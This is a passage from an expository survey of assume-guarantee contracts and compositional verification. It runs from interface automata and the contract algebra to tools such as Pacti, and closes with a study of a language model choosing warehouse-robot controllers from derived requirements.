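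The second test, on a protocol based on Raft that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent, went better. The servers elect a leader for each numbered term, copy the leader's list of requests (the log), and commit a request once a majority of servers have it. They must never commit two different requests at the same position in the log. Endive failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol. When Dardik and Kang divided it into elections, logs and committed requests, Endive found the invariant for committed requests in 19.8 seconds but failed on the other two parts, so they wrote those invariants by hand. They also wrote an invariant for the whole protocol and machine-checked all the proofs.

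| Part | Conditions in the invariant | Steps in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 7 | 188 |
| Logs | 9 | 123 |
| Committed requests | 2 | 61 |
| *Total for the parts* | *18* | *372* |
| Whole protocol, proved directly | 17 | 1,686 |

Splitting the protocol did not reduce the number of conditions, but the proofs were four and a half times shorter in total, partly because the conditions were simpler. For example, the direct invariant includes an intricate condition that relates a server's log to the terms and logs of other servers. The local invariant for the logs doesn't need this condition, because it can assume the facts about leaders that the election component guarantees.

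Lamport could reply that this compares two different invariants rather than two ways of proving the same one. The local invariants together hold for the whole protocol, so a direct proof of similar length could use them, with the contracts as lemmas. But nobody had those invariants before the protocol was split. Lamport had argued that decomposition leaves the hard part of the proof untouched, and here it seems to have made that part easier. The evidence comes from only one protocol, and from researchers who were developing the method and had to find a good division themselves.

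Dardik and Kang also point out that the election component guarantees, among other things, that each term has at most one leader. MongoDB's engineers could therefore switch to a new election scheme that met the same contract and redo only the 188-step proof. The other 184 steps would still be valid. Lamport's comparison leaves out this saving because it covers a single proof of a finished design.

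## Interface automata and modal specifications, from 2001

The assumption learned for the water tank was a small machine that allowed *drain* only immediately after *fill*. In 2001 Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed writing a component's whole specification as a single machine containing both the assumption and the guarantee. Their *interface automaton* doesn't have to accept every input in every state, and its assumption is that it won't receive an input in a state that doesn't accept it. If the tank's automaton has no *drain* step in its empty state, whoever connects the tank must ensure that nothing drains it when it is empty.

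De Alfaro and Henzinger (2001), in *Interface theories for component-based design*, distinguish component models, which describe how a component behaves in any environment, from interface models, which describe what it requires of its environment. Nancy Lynch's I/O automata look like interface automata but are component models. Henzinger points out in the lecture *Interface-based Design 3* that they must accept every input in every state. An I/O automaton for the tank would need a *drain* step even when the tank is empty, perhaps leading to a state called "pump broken".

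### A sender and its user

Each step of an interface automaton is labelled with one of three kinds of action. The environment controls the *inputs*, written with a question mark, and the component controls its *outputs*, written with an exclamation mark. The component also performs *internal* actions, which nothing outside it can observe.

Henzinger's main example is a component that sends messages over an unreliable channel. It takes a message from a user (*msg*), passes it to the channel (*send*) and waits for the channel to report success (*ack*) or failure (*nack*). If the first attempt fails, it tries once more. It then reports success (*ok*) or failure (*fail*) to the user.

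| State | Steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | *msg?* leads to 1 |
| 1 | *send!* leads to 2 |
| 2 | *ack?* leads to 5, *nack?* leads to 3 |
| 3 | *send!* leads to 4 |
| 4 | *ack?* leads to 5, *nack?* leads to 6 |
| 5 | *ok!* leads to 0 |
| 6 | *fail!* leads to 0 |

The user has two states. In state A it may emit *msg* and move to B, and in B it accepts *ok* and returns to A. Its inputs also include *fail*, which neither state accepts.

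The *product* of two automata has one state for each pair of their states. An action that is an output of one automaton and an input of the other happens in both at once and becomes internal to the product. Any other action happens in one automaton while the other stays in its current state. The sender and user have 7 × 2 = 14 pairs of states, but only seven are reachable: 0A, 1B, 2B, 3B, 4B, 5B and 6B.

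An *error state* is a pair in which one component can emit a shared action that the other doesn't accept. Here 6B is an error state, because the sender can emit *fail* and the user has no step for it. That doesn't yet make the two incompatible, since a suitable channel might keep them out of 6B. Henzinger's procedure finds out:

1. Build the product.
2. Mark the error states.
3. Mark any state with an internal or output step to a marked state, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
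4. If the initial state is marked, the components are incompatible. Otherwise delete the marked states, and what remains is the interface of the composed system.

Step 3 ignores inputs because the environment can withhold them. The only transition into 6B is the input *nack* from 4B, so the marking stops there. The composed interface accepts *ack* or *nack* after the first *send*, but only *ack* after the second, so it assumes that the channel never fails twice on the same message. Neither component makes this assumption alone. The sender accepts two failures, and the user's automaton doesn't mention the channel.

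The pruned product also shows which channels will work. The most permissive channel accepts *send* and replies with *ack* or *nack*. After a *nack*, it accepts another *send* and replies with *ack*. Henzinger calls this the most general *helpful environment*.

The marking can spread further. Suppose the sender could also emit *fail* in state 4 without waiting for a reply. Then 4B is an error state. The sender moves from 3B to 4B by its own output, so 3B is marked too, and the channel must never report a failure at all. If the sender could emit *fail* this way in state 2, the marking would spread from 2B to 1B through *send*, and then to 0A through *msg*, which is now internal. The initial state would then be marked, so no channel could prevent an error.

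This procedure solves a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the components choose everything else. It takes time proportional to the size of the product, but the product grows exponentially with the number of components.

The same game can handle shared resources. In Henzinger's *Interface-based Design 4*, a motor driver's interface has the states *stop*, *slow* and *fast*, which draw 0, 1 and 2 units of power. If two such motors share a supply of 3 units, they exceed the limit only when both run fast, which is one of their nine joint states. Treating that state as an error gives a composed interface that prevents one motor from entering *fast* while the other is in it. A battery needs a limit on the energy used over a whole run rather than in each state, and algorithms can also solve that game in polynomial time. Rely and guarantee relations could not limit the total energy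 that two submodels take from one battery.

### Some environment or every environment

De Alfaro and Henzinger's test is *optimistic* because two components are compatible if some environment lets them work together without errors. The *pessimistic* test requires that no environment can lead them into an error. In *Modal Interface Automata*, Lüttgen and Vogler (2013) compare the two tests on an example similar to the sender. Under the pessimistic test, the sender and its user are incompatible because a channel that fails twice would lead them into an error. If a system has no inputs left, the environment has none to withhold, so the two tests agree.

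The optimistic test lets engineers check part of a system without knowing the interfaces of the rest, which *Interface-based design* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2005) calls *incremental design*. For example, a team can connect the sender to the user before choosing a channel. The composed interface then becomes a requirement for the channel.

The pessimistic answer is the relevant one when nobody can choose the channel. A radio link in a storm, for example, may fail twice whatever the interface assumes. *Interface Automata for Choreographies* (2019) is similarly strict about choreographies, which are global descriptions of who sends what to whom. Choreographies are meant to specify systems that never reach error states, so the paper's composition is designed to find all such states.

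At the outer edge of a world model, the environment consists of things like weather and customers, which the modeler usually cannot choose. Optimistic composition of the submodels is still informative, because it collects their joint assumptions about that environment. Someone then has to check those assumptions against the world.

### Accepting more and emitting less

A replacement for the sender has to work with every user and channel that suited the original. Under *alternating simulation*, a component F refines an interface G if we can pair up their states, starting with the initial ones, so that for every pair (f, g):

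- if g accepts an input, f accepts it too, and the steps lead to another pair;
- if f can emit an output, g can emit it too, perhaps after some internal steps, and this again leads to a pair.

So F may accept more inputs than G and emit fewer outputs. Henzinger's example is a new sender with an additional input, *once*, for messages that it should try to send only one time. It refines the old sender because existing users never emit *once*, so the new input doesn't affect them. A sender that could also emit *busy* would not refine the old one, since an existing user might be unable to accept *busy*.

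Ordinary simulation has only one clause, which requires G to match every step of F, including inputs. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that this is wrong for inputs because it lets a replacement accept fewer inputs than the original, so a neighbour that worked with the original may emit something the replacement refuses. Liskov and Wing's subtype rule has the same two directions.

This definition implies a principle that Henzinger, in *Interface-based Design 2*, calls *independent implementability*. If interfaces G and G′ are compatible, F refines G, and F′ refines G′, then F and F′ are compatible and their composition refines the composition of G and G′. Two suppliers can therefore implement their own interfaces without consulting each other.

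Checking refinement takes time quadratic in the combined size of the two automata. Checking that program code conforms to its interface is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every program. Interface automata therefore make it fast to check that contracts fit together, but they don't make it easier to check that each part meets its contract.

When a submodel G represents a real device F, F must refine G, so the model may include outputs that the device never produces but must include every output that it can produce. A generator model that leaves out sudden shutdowns would pass every compatibility check with its neighbours, but the result would not apply to a real generator that can shut down suddenly.

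### Why circular proofs need no special rule

The two rooms can be written as interface automata that take turns to update their temperatures and announce the result. Each room's interface accepts from its neighbour only deviations of up to 10 degrees, and announces only deviations of up to 10. The interfaces are compatible because neither can announce a value that the other does not accept. The earlier calculation that came to 9 shows that each room refines its interface. Independent implementability then gives the result for the pair without a circular rule, even though each room's guarantee depends on the other's.

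Siirtola, Tripakis and Heljanko (2015), in *When Do We (Not) Need Complex Assume-Guarantee Rules?*, proved that all assume-guarantee rules for interface automata are sound and that a single simple rule can replace them. Its premises only require each component to refine its own specification. For labelled transition systems, which are state machines that don't distinguish inputs from outputs, some rules are unsound, and the simple rule can't replace all the sound ones.

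The specification of one component already contains its assumption about the other, as the inputs it refuses. The definition of refinement therefore includes the argument about the earliest violation that justified Jones's parallel rule. As long as a component has received only inputs that its interface accepts, alternating simulation requires the interface to allow the component's next output.

Neither of the two ways in which circular proofs went wrong can arise with interface automata. Instant loops, such as x = y with y = x, can't occur because actions happen one at a time and each output belongs to one component. The other failure involved processes that copied zeros forever when they were supposed to reach 1 eventually, and an interface automaton can't express that goal.

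### Requiring that something happens

An interface automaton can't require an output. A component with a single state that never emits anything can satisfy the first clause of alternating simulation by accepting every input, and it satisfies the second because it has no outputs to match. Lüttgen and Vogler call this component *BlackHole* and note that it refines every interface with the same inputs and outputs. A sender that accepts messages but never contacts the channel is therefore formally a correct implementation of Henzinger's sender.

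Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski (2007), in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, solved this by borrowing from *modal* specifications, which Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen had developed in the late 1980s. A modal specification has two kinds of step. A *must* step is required, a *may* step is allowed, and a step that is missing altogether is forbidden. Every must step is also a may step. Refinement again has two clauses:

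- the implementation must have every step that the specification requires;
- the specification must allow every step that the implementation has.

Larsen and colleagues proved that this relation coincides with alternating simulation when all inputs are must steps, all outputs are may steps, and unlisted inputs are allowed. But a designer can now also label an output "must", and labelling *send* that way rules out the silent sender. Inputs and outputs still need to be distinguished, because pruning depends on who controls each step.

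Their main example is a fuller version of the sender. It must pass packets on and must report failures, but it may or may not ask the hardware whether the link is up. When this sender is composed with a user that never accepts a failure report and the result is pruned, the composition works as long as the physical link never goes down. They also describe a second pruning method, for a manufacturer choosing parts from a catalogue. This method deletes only the states from which an error is unavoidable. It keeps the "link down" message because at least one choice of parts can receive that message without producing a failure report.

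Larsen and colleagues say that their interfaces can express liveness, but a must step is weaker than the liveness properties defined earlier, because it requires only that the step be available in that state. A sender that must be able to *send*, and may also write to a log, could keep writing to the log forever and never send. *Compositional assume-guarantee reasoning for input/output component theories* (Chilton, Jonsson and Kwiatkowska, 2014) instead builds progress requirements into the specifications of a variant of interface automata, and gives sound and complete rules for that variant.

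Raclet and colleagues showed that the 2007 theory also had a flaw. If reporting failure is only a may step, a new sender that never reports failure refines the old one. The new sender and the same user have no error state when composed, so the new pair accepts a second *nack*. Pruning removed the second *nack* from the old pair's interface, and in a modal specification a missing step is forbidden. The new pair therefore doesn't refine the old pair's interface, even though each part refines its own specification.

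The mistake is treating an assumption about the channel as a prohibition on the sender. In the *modal interfaces* of Raclet and colleagues, a pruned input leads to a special state where anything may happen. Lüttgen and Vogler get the same effect by always allowing the inputs that a specification doesn't list. Unlike modal interfaces, their theory also covers nondeterministic specifications, in which one action may lead to different states.

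### Combining viewpoints and finding the missing part

Different teams often write separate requirements for the same component. A component meets the *conjunction* of two specifications exactly when it meets both. For interface automata, a conjunction always has an implementation because BlackHole meets every specification, so conflicts between the teams' requirements never show up.

Modal specifications reveal conflicts between requirements. Suppose the reliability team requires the sender to try again after a failure, and the battery team forbids more than one *send* per message. After the first *nack*, one specification requires *send* and the other forbids it, so this state is inconsistent. The state before it must accept *nack*, which leads only to an inconsistent state, so it is inconsistent too. The state before that must *send*, and the initial state must accept *msg*, so both are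 also inconsistent and no sender can satisfy both teams. If the reliability team changes the second attempt to a may step, a sender that tries only once satisfies both.

Given a specification for the whole system and one for a known part, the *quotient* is the most permissive specification for the missing part that ensures the composed system meets its specification. Suppose an action occurs only when both parts take part in it. If the whole system's specification forbids the action and the known part's allows it, the missing part must forbid it. If both specifications require the action, the missing part must require it too. If the whole system's specification requires the action but the known part's only allows it, no missing part can guarantee it, because some implementations of the known part leave the action out.

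The most general helpful environment is the same idea, with "no errors" as the specification of the whole. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) shows that a general theory of quotients covers both interface automata and contracts written as pairs of assumptions and guarantees.

### Deadlines

Real-time versions soon followed, including *Timed interfaces* by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Stoelinga (2002), which Henzinger cites in *Automata for Specifying Component Interfaces* (2003). Timed specifications add clocks, so a step can have a deadline. In the timed theory that Larsen's group at Aalborg University later developed with colleagues elsewhere, refinement treats waiting much like an output, so the specification must allow any wait that the implementation can make. This is another way to rule out BlackHole, which waits forever and therefore misses any deadline for an output.

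Suppose the sender must emit each *send* and each report within 1 second of the event that triggers it, and the channel must reply within 4 seconds. The slowest run with two attempts takes 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 11 seconds. The sender and channel together therefore refine the specification "the user gets an answer within 12 seconds", but not the specification with a 10-second limit. If the channel may take 5 seconds to reply, the slowest run takes 13 seconds, so they no longer refine the 12-second specification either.

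ECDAR, a tool from the Aalborg group, automates such checks. It can also compose timed specifications, take their conjunctions and compute quotients. Clocks have infinitely many possible values, so the tool represents them with inequalities such as "at most 4 seconds since *send*".

Even with good tools, interface automata are hard to read as contracts. The assumption that the channel never fails twice appears in the composed interface only as a missing step, which a reader has to notice. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers in industry find it natural to write the assumption and the guarantee separately, and find interface theories less intuitive, although interface theories generally have the most efficient algorithms. Some researchers have proposed translating assumption-guarantee pairs into interface models and running the algorithms there,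 but according to Incer and colleagues, engineers then can't trace the results back to the assumptions and guarantees they wrote.

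## The algebra of contracts, from 2007

Engineers can still calculate with contracts when they write the assumption and the guarantee as two separate statements. SPEEDS, a European research project on embedded systems (the computers built into machines such as cars and aircraft), produced a method for doing this, and Benveniste and colleagues set out its mathematics in 2007. The project had to combine contracts from suppliers responsible for different parts, as well as contracts from teams that looked at the same part from different *viewpoints*, such as function, timing and fault tolerance.

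*The Quotient in Preorder Theories* traces the algebra of contracts to Negulescu's *process spaces*, a theory of concurrent programs. The SPEEDS project later extended the idea to machines of any kind, including ones with continuous physical behaviour.

### One contract as two sets

A contract (A, G) is again a pair of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component M meets the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, and an environment E is acceptable if E ⊆ A. Each behaviour is a whole history, so the same definitions apply in discrete and continuous time.

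Different pairs can make the same demand. Suppose a pump's contract assumes a supply below 250 volts and guarantees a flow of at least 5 litres a minute. Adding histories with 2 litres a minute at 300 volts to G changes nothing, because the pump owed nothing in those histories anyway. *Saturation* gives all such pairs one standard form by adding every behaviour outside A to the guarantee:

(A, G) becomes (A, G ∪ ¬A),

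where ¬A is the set of behaviours not in A. The new guarantee contains exactly the behaviours for which "A implies G" is true, so a component meets a saturated contract when M ⊆ G. Every behaviour now belongs to A, to G or to both.

For saturated contracts, (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) when A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. Engineers use this test to decide whether a supplier's contract can replace the one in the design. Saturation lets the test accept cases like the overdraft account, whose guarantee was weaker than the original only where the original assumption was false.

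### Four operations

The formulas below are for saturated contracts. In the last row, (A, G) is the contract for the whole system and (A₁, G₁) is the contract for a part that the team already has.

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ | Specify a system built from two parts |
| Conjunction | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ | Make one part meet two contracts |
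| Merging | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) | Combine viewpoints that apply together |
| Quotient | A ∩ G₁ | (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) | Specify a missing part |

In a composition, each part may supply some of what the other assumes, so the environment doesn't have to satisfy both assumptions in full. The set ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) contains the histories in which at least one part breaks its contract. These can't occur if both parts meet their contracts, so the environment doesn't have to prevent them.

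Composition preserves implementation. If M₁ and M₂ meet their saturated contracts, then M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂. Every behaviour of the composed system belongs to both M₁ and M₂, so it belongs to G₁ ∩ G₂, which is the composite guarantee.

Each part's assumption must also hold. Take a behaviour that both M₁ and an acceptable environment of the whole system allow. It lies in G₁. If it also lies in A₁ ∩ A₂, the second part's assumption holds. Otherwise it lies outside G₁ ∩ G₂, and since it is in G₁, it must be outside G₂. By saturation, everything outside G₂ is in A₂, so the second part's assumption holds in this case too. The same argument works for the first part. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define composition as the strongest contract with these properties.

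Conjunction and merging both combine viewpoints, but they differ when only one assumption holds. In Benveniste and colleagues' example, a control unit should set an output y to true exactly when inputs a and b are both true. A monitoring unit watches it, and either unit can fail. One contract assumes that the control unit works and guarantees y = (a and b). The other assumes that the monitor works and guarantees that y is never true while a is false.

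The conjunction of these contracts assumes only that the two units don't both fail, so the second guarantee still applies if the control unit fails alone. The merged contract would assume that neither unit fails, which would remove the second guarantee in the only case where it adds anything. Merging suits specifications like a chip's datasheet, which lists limits on voltage and temperature and guarantees the stated function and speed only when both are respected.

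Composition distributes over conjunction, so a company can combine viewpoints first or suppliers first and get the same contract. With merging, the order can matter, and Incer and colleagues advise combining the viewpoints of each part before composing the parts.

The quotient is again the weakest contract for a missing part. That part may assume that the outside world satisfies A and that the existing part delivers G₁. It must deliver G and ensure that A₁, the existing part's assumption, holds. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, report that nobody had an explicit formula for the quotient before their group's work.

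### The two rooms in the algebra

Let X be the set of histories in which the first room always stays within 10 degrees, and Y the same for the second room. The two contracts are (Y, X) and (X, Y). After saturation they become (Y, X ∪ ¬Y) and (X, Y ∪ ¬X). There are four kinds of history to check:

| First room stays within 10 | Second room stays within 10 | In first guarantee | In second guarantee | In composite guarantee | In composite assumption |
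|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The composite assumption includes the first row because both original assumptions hold there, and the next two because one room has broken its contract. Together, these rows give X ∪ Y, meaning that at most one room exceeds 10 degrees. If that assumption holds, the composite guarantee implies that both rooms are within the limit.

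But these rooms have no environment except each other, so nothing outside them can make the assumption true. The contract we wanted has no assumption and guarantees X ∩ Y. The composite contract doesn't refine it, because its assumption still excludes the last row of the table, where both rooms may stay 50 degrees above target forever.

Misra and Chandy's stronger contract dealt with that history by requiring each guarantee to last one step longer than its assumption. Let P₁ be the set of histories in which the first room stays within the limit at steps 0 to n whenever the second has done so at steps 0 to n − 1, for every n. It seems natural to write the first contract as (Y, P₁). Saturation then undoes the improvement:

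- If the second room always stays within 10 degrees, P₁ requires the first room to do the same.
- If the second room ever strays, saturation adds the history to the guarantee, whatever the first room did and whenever it did it.

The result is X ∪ ¬Y, the same guarantee we had before. The saturated contract allows a history in which the first room jumps to 50 degrees at step 3 and the second does so at step 7, even though that history breaks P₁.

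We can keep the order of events by putting all of it in the guarantee and assuming nothing. Let B be the set of all behaviours, so that assuming B means assuming nothing. The contracts are now (B, P₁) and (B, P₂), where P₂ is P₁ with the rooms exchanged. Saturation doesn't change them, because no behaviour lies outside B. The composite assumption is B, so no leftover assumption remains. The composite guarantee is P₁ ∩ P₂, which equals X ∩ Y by the earlier induction over time steps. Both rooms meet these contracts, since they start within the limit and each new temperature depends only on the previous ones.

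The drawback is that the contracts no longer reveal when a neighbouring component is unsuitable. Suppose a furnace that always runs 50 degrees hot replaces the second room. With the original contract, the composite assumption becomes "the furnace does not run 50 degrees hot". No environment can make this true, so the mismatch is obvious. With (B, P₁), the composite contract still accepts every environment but guarantees almost nothing about the first room.

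### Assumptions that form a loop

Larger networks have the same problem. Kanno and colleagues (September 2026) divide a network of controlled devices into groups and give each group a contract. The whole network meets its requirement when every device meets its own temporal requirement, such as "the level stays in range for 300 seconds".

One can test a division by drawing an arrow from one group to another if the first could behave in a way that breaks the second's assumption. Kanno and colleagues prove that the contracts imply the network requirement exactly when two conditions hold. Each device's own requirement must imply whatever its neighbours assume about it, and the arrows must not form a cycle. The two rooms satisfy the first condition but not the second, because there is an arrow in each direction between them.

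An engineer can remove a cycle by putting the devices in one group, but then has to design their controllers together. Kanno and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated ring of 12 devices, each with a pump and two tanks. A group fails if its controller cannot guarantee that the group meets its requirements whatever its neighbours do.

| Division | Longest computation for one group | Result |
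|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of one | 0.34 s | most groups fail |
| 3 groups of four | 5.28 s | one group fails |
| 2 groups of six | 27.28 s | both succeed |
| 1 group of twelve | 161.89 s | succeeds |
| 4 groups of two to four, chosen by hand | 5.44 s | all succeed |

The last division worked because it placed devices with loose requirements at the edges of the groups, where they had to operate next to devices whose behaviour was unpredictable.

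Another form of the method lets engineers regroup the devices freely without rechecking the contracts. On a ring, this is possible only if at most one device makes an assumption its neighbour could break. All the others must plan for anything the neighbouring pump can do. The "one step longer" approach lets every device make useful assumptions, but it demands more of every controller, and Kanno and colleagues know of no method for building such controllers for temporal requirements in general.

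### A general theory, checked by machine

By the 2010s there were many kinds of contract, including pairs of sets, interface automata and modal interfaces. Benveniste and a larger group proposed a general theory that covers them all. The theory does not specify what a component is, and it defines a contract as a set of acceptable environments together with a set of acceptable implementations. It derives each operation on contracts from the operation's purpose. For example, the conjunction of two contracts is the weakest contract that refines both.

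*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalises the pairs of sets in the proof assistant Coq and proves that their formulas agree with the general definitions. As far as Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin knew, nobody had machine-checked either theory before, although engineers were already relying on such theories to verify critical systems. The paper itself illustrates why machine-checking is worth doing, because its printed formula for conjunction swaps the union and the intersection, while the formula in the Coq code is correct.

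The proofs establish that the operations satisfy their definitions, but they don't make the general theory easier to calculate with. In their work on hypercontracts, Incer and colleagues object that the theory treats contracts as unstructured sets and gives no explicit formula for the quotient.

### Requirements on sets of behaviours

The pairs of sets can express only requirements that each history meets or breaks by itself, which excludes requirements on averages. Suppose a server answers in 1 second half the time and in 9 seconds the other half, and its owner requires an average of at most 5 seconds. No single answer breaks this requirement. A new server that always takes 9 seconds has only behaviours that the old one had, so it counts as a refinement, even though its average of 9 seconds is over the limit.

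A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on a component's whole set of behaviours. Secrecy is the standard example. Incer and colleagues consider a system with a secret input S, a public input P and an output O. O must not depend on S when the user has no special privileges.

No ordinary contract can express this, even when P is fixed and S and O are single bits. A component that always outputs 0 keeps S secret, and so does one that always outputs 1. A guarantee that accepts both components must contain all four combinations of S and O, so it also accepts a component that copies S to O. The leak in the copying component shows up only when we compare two behaviours that have the same P and different values of S.

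Refinement can also destroy secrecy. A component that outputs the result of a coin toss reveals nothing about S, and it can produce all four combinations of S and the output. The copying component produces only two of them, so it is a valid replacement under the ordinary definition of refinement. Incer and colleagues use a stricter definition of secrecy, in which the same public inputs must give the same public outputs. Any component that passes this test still passes after losing some of its behaviours, but the test also rejects the harmless coin toss.

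A *hypercontract* uses sets of components instead of sets of behaviours. One set contains the acceptable environments and the other contains the acceptable complete systems. A component meets the hypercontract if joining it to any acceptable environment gives an acceptable system. A hypercontract can therefore exclude the copying component even though each of that component's behaviours is allowed. The theory has explicit formulas for composition and quotient. However, sets of components are much larger than sets of behaviours, and Incer and colleagues give finite descriptions only for hyperproperties that still hold when behaviours are removed, so their descriptions don't cover average response time.

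### Removing internal variables

Even for ordinary contracts, the formulas produce results that people find hard to use, because they contain the system's internal variables and get longer with every operation. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that returns contracts written only in terms of a system's inputs and outputs.

Their example has two buffers in a row. The first takes an input i and produces o, and the second takes o and produces p.

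- *First buffer:* assumes i ≤ 2, guarantees o ≤ i.
- *Second buffer:* assumes o ≤ 1, guarantees p ≤ o.

Before saturation, the composition formula gives the assumption

(i ≤ 2 and o ≤ 1) or (i ≤ 2 and o > i) or (o ≤ 1 and p > o).

Someone who uses the pair controls only i, so this isn't much help. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which uses Pacti to locate faults, calls the first bracket the *stem* and the other two *failure terms*, since in each of them one buffer's assumption holds but its guarantee doesn't. Pacti simplifies the formula as follows:

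1. It looks for a condition on i alone that ensures o ≤ 1. Because the first buffer guarantees o ≤ i, the condition i ≤ 1 is enough.
2. It drops i ≤ 2, which i ≤ 1 already implies, and discards the failure terms.
3. It combines o ≤ i and p ≤ o into p ≤ i, which no longer mentions o.

The contract for the pair is "assume i ≤ 1, guarantee p ≤ i".

In general this contract is weaker than the exact composition, with a stricter assumption or a looser guarantee. This is safe because a system that meets the exact contract also meets the weaker one. For a quotient, Pacti instead returns a stronger contract than the exact one, so any part that meets it will still complete the system.

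Pacti returns an error if each component's assumption depends on the other's output, so it won't compose the original contracts for the two rooms. The error at least prevents anyone from overlooking the leftover assumption.

### Contracts over time

The first version of Pacti handled linear inequalities with no notion of time. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (October 2026) extends it to contracts in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract can contain conditions that must hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often. Conditions may also refer to what happens a fixed number of steps ahead.

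Removing variables is harder here because the exact answer may not be expressible in GR(1). Suppose p is an internal variable, and we want a condition on s such that, whenever p is true infinitely often, p and s are true together infinitely often. The only safe condition is that s eventually becomes true and stays true, since otherwise p could be true only when s is false. GR(1) cannot express this condition, so the new method gives a GR(1) answer that is safe but may not be exact.

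The test case was an emergency braking system with a supervisor that sets the speed, a vehicle that follows it, and a predictor of the distance left to an obstacle. Composing the contracts produced a condition that none of them contained, that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away whenever there is no warning. With an obstacle at 16 metres, the supervisor receives no warning and may command 1.6 metres per second, but the vehicle assumes that any command to keep moving is at least 2 metres per second. Warnings start at 15 metres, so the composite contract assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away, but a slowly approaching obstacle has to pass through that range. The calculation is correct, so one of the contracts needs to change.

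The quotient gave the contract for a supervisor that would work with the existing vehicle. The system had to keep the vehicle's speed, in metres per second, at least 1 below the distance to the obstacle in metres. The vehicle can exceed its commanded speed by 0.5, so the supervisor must command at most the distance minus 1.5. It must also satisfy the vehicle's assumptions, such as a command of zero when stopping. Pacti computed the composition and the quotient in a median of 0.93 seconds.

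The method was sound in all 16,000 random checks against an exact procedure, but it was often too cautious. On nontrivial problems, it gave the exact answer 78.6% of the time when weakening a formula and 35.3% of the time when strengthening one. Composition strengthens assumptions, so a team may reject environments in which the system would work. In one example, the method returns a condition that nothing can satisfy, because it works forward from each step and does not use a fact about the previous step.

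Running time depends mainly on how many variables the tool has to remove. In one family of true-or-false problems, going from two variables to six raised the time from 0.06 seconds to 27 seconds, and eight variables took more than 600 seconds. Conditions that must recur forever took much less time to handle. The method took at most 0.36 seconds with eight of them, while an exact method based on automata took 62 seconds with five and more than 300 seconds with six. The exact method was faster when there were many variables to remove.

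### Contracts for a missing part

Incer, Badithela and colleagues use the same tool, Pacti, to compute a quotient for a car that must behave safely at a crosswalk. The car's controller is finished, but its camera system is still to be built. The required probability of correct behaviour rises as the car gets closer to the crosswalk. From the contracts for the car and the controller, Pacti calculates how often the camera system must recognise a pedestrian. At distance d, the rate must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d, which is about 96% at d = 1. The quotient also requires a rate of at least 60% at every distance, because the controller's contract assumes it. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, this minimum is the stricter requirement.

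A person writing the camera's requirements by hand could easily forget that second condition. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) tests what happens when a language model, which works only from the requirements it receives, is given the task. A simulated warehouse robot had to drive 12 metres to a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. Everything was fixed except the controller, which set the robot's speed and turning rate.

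The fixed components' contracts all included assumptions about that controller. For example, the perception system located people accurately only if the robot turned no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view, because the camera image and the laser scan didn't line up during faster turns. The quotient automatically includes this limit on turning speed, which a requirement covering only the mission would leave out.

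Damera and colleagues compared the mission-only requirement with the one derived from the quotient, using 384 ready-made designs. Of these, 112 met the mission-only requirement, but 88 of those could break the system's requirement when the other components performed at the limits of their contracts. Twelve designs met the requirement derived from the quotient, and all of them were safe.

Ordinary testing would have missed the difference. The language model picked one design under the derived requirement. It picked repeatedly under the mission-only requirement, and some of those picks were unsafe. One unsafe design completed all 30 standard runs without coming too close to the worker. Damera and colleagues then searched for a harder setting that the contracts still allowed. In that setting, the unsafe design broke the distance limit in 6 of 22 runs and came as close as 0.14 metres, while the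 design chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all four runs.

They also prove that tests with ideal stand-ins for the other components cannot always separate safe controllers from unsafe ones. An ideal stand-in keeps working even when the controller breaks the stand-in's assumption. In one case, a controller that spun too fast before docking passed every such test. In the full simulation, all nine runs ended with the robot reporting that it had docked while standing 0.26 metres from the dock.

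The experiment is weaker evidence that quotients work better than careful instructions. A third version of the task gave the same limits in ordinary language, and the model chose a design from it that was also safe in all 30 standard runs. The model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, had to choose from a menu because it never wrote a controller that passed the tests under any version of the task. The stronger argument for calculating the requirement is that it makes maintenance easier, since the quotient changes whenever a neighbour's contract does.

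The derived requirement was also stricter than the quotient. A controller receives only a delayed and slightly inaccurate report of its distance from the worker, so the engineers had to add a margin by hand. In an earlier test with 288 designs, the quotient admitted exactly the 24 that were safe, and the version with the margin admitted 12. When the perception system's permitted delay doubled to 0.8 seconds, 12 designs were still safe, but the version with the margin admitted none.

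A quotient can even require something that no component can do, because its sets contain complete histories and the algebra allows an output to depend on what happens later. For example, one of the robot's obligations limits how fast it may turn during the two seconds before each stop, which a controller can't apply directly unless it knows when it will next stop. Damera and colleagues' controller met this obligation by never turning faster than 0.8 radians per second.

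## Tools and case studies in aerospace and automotive engineering, from 2006

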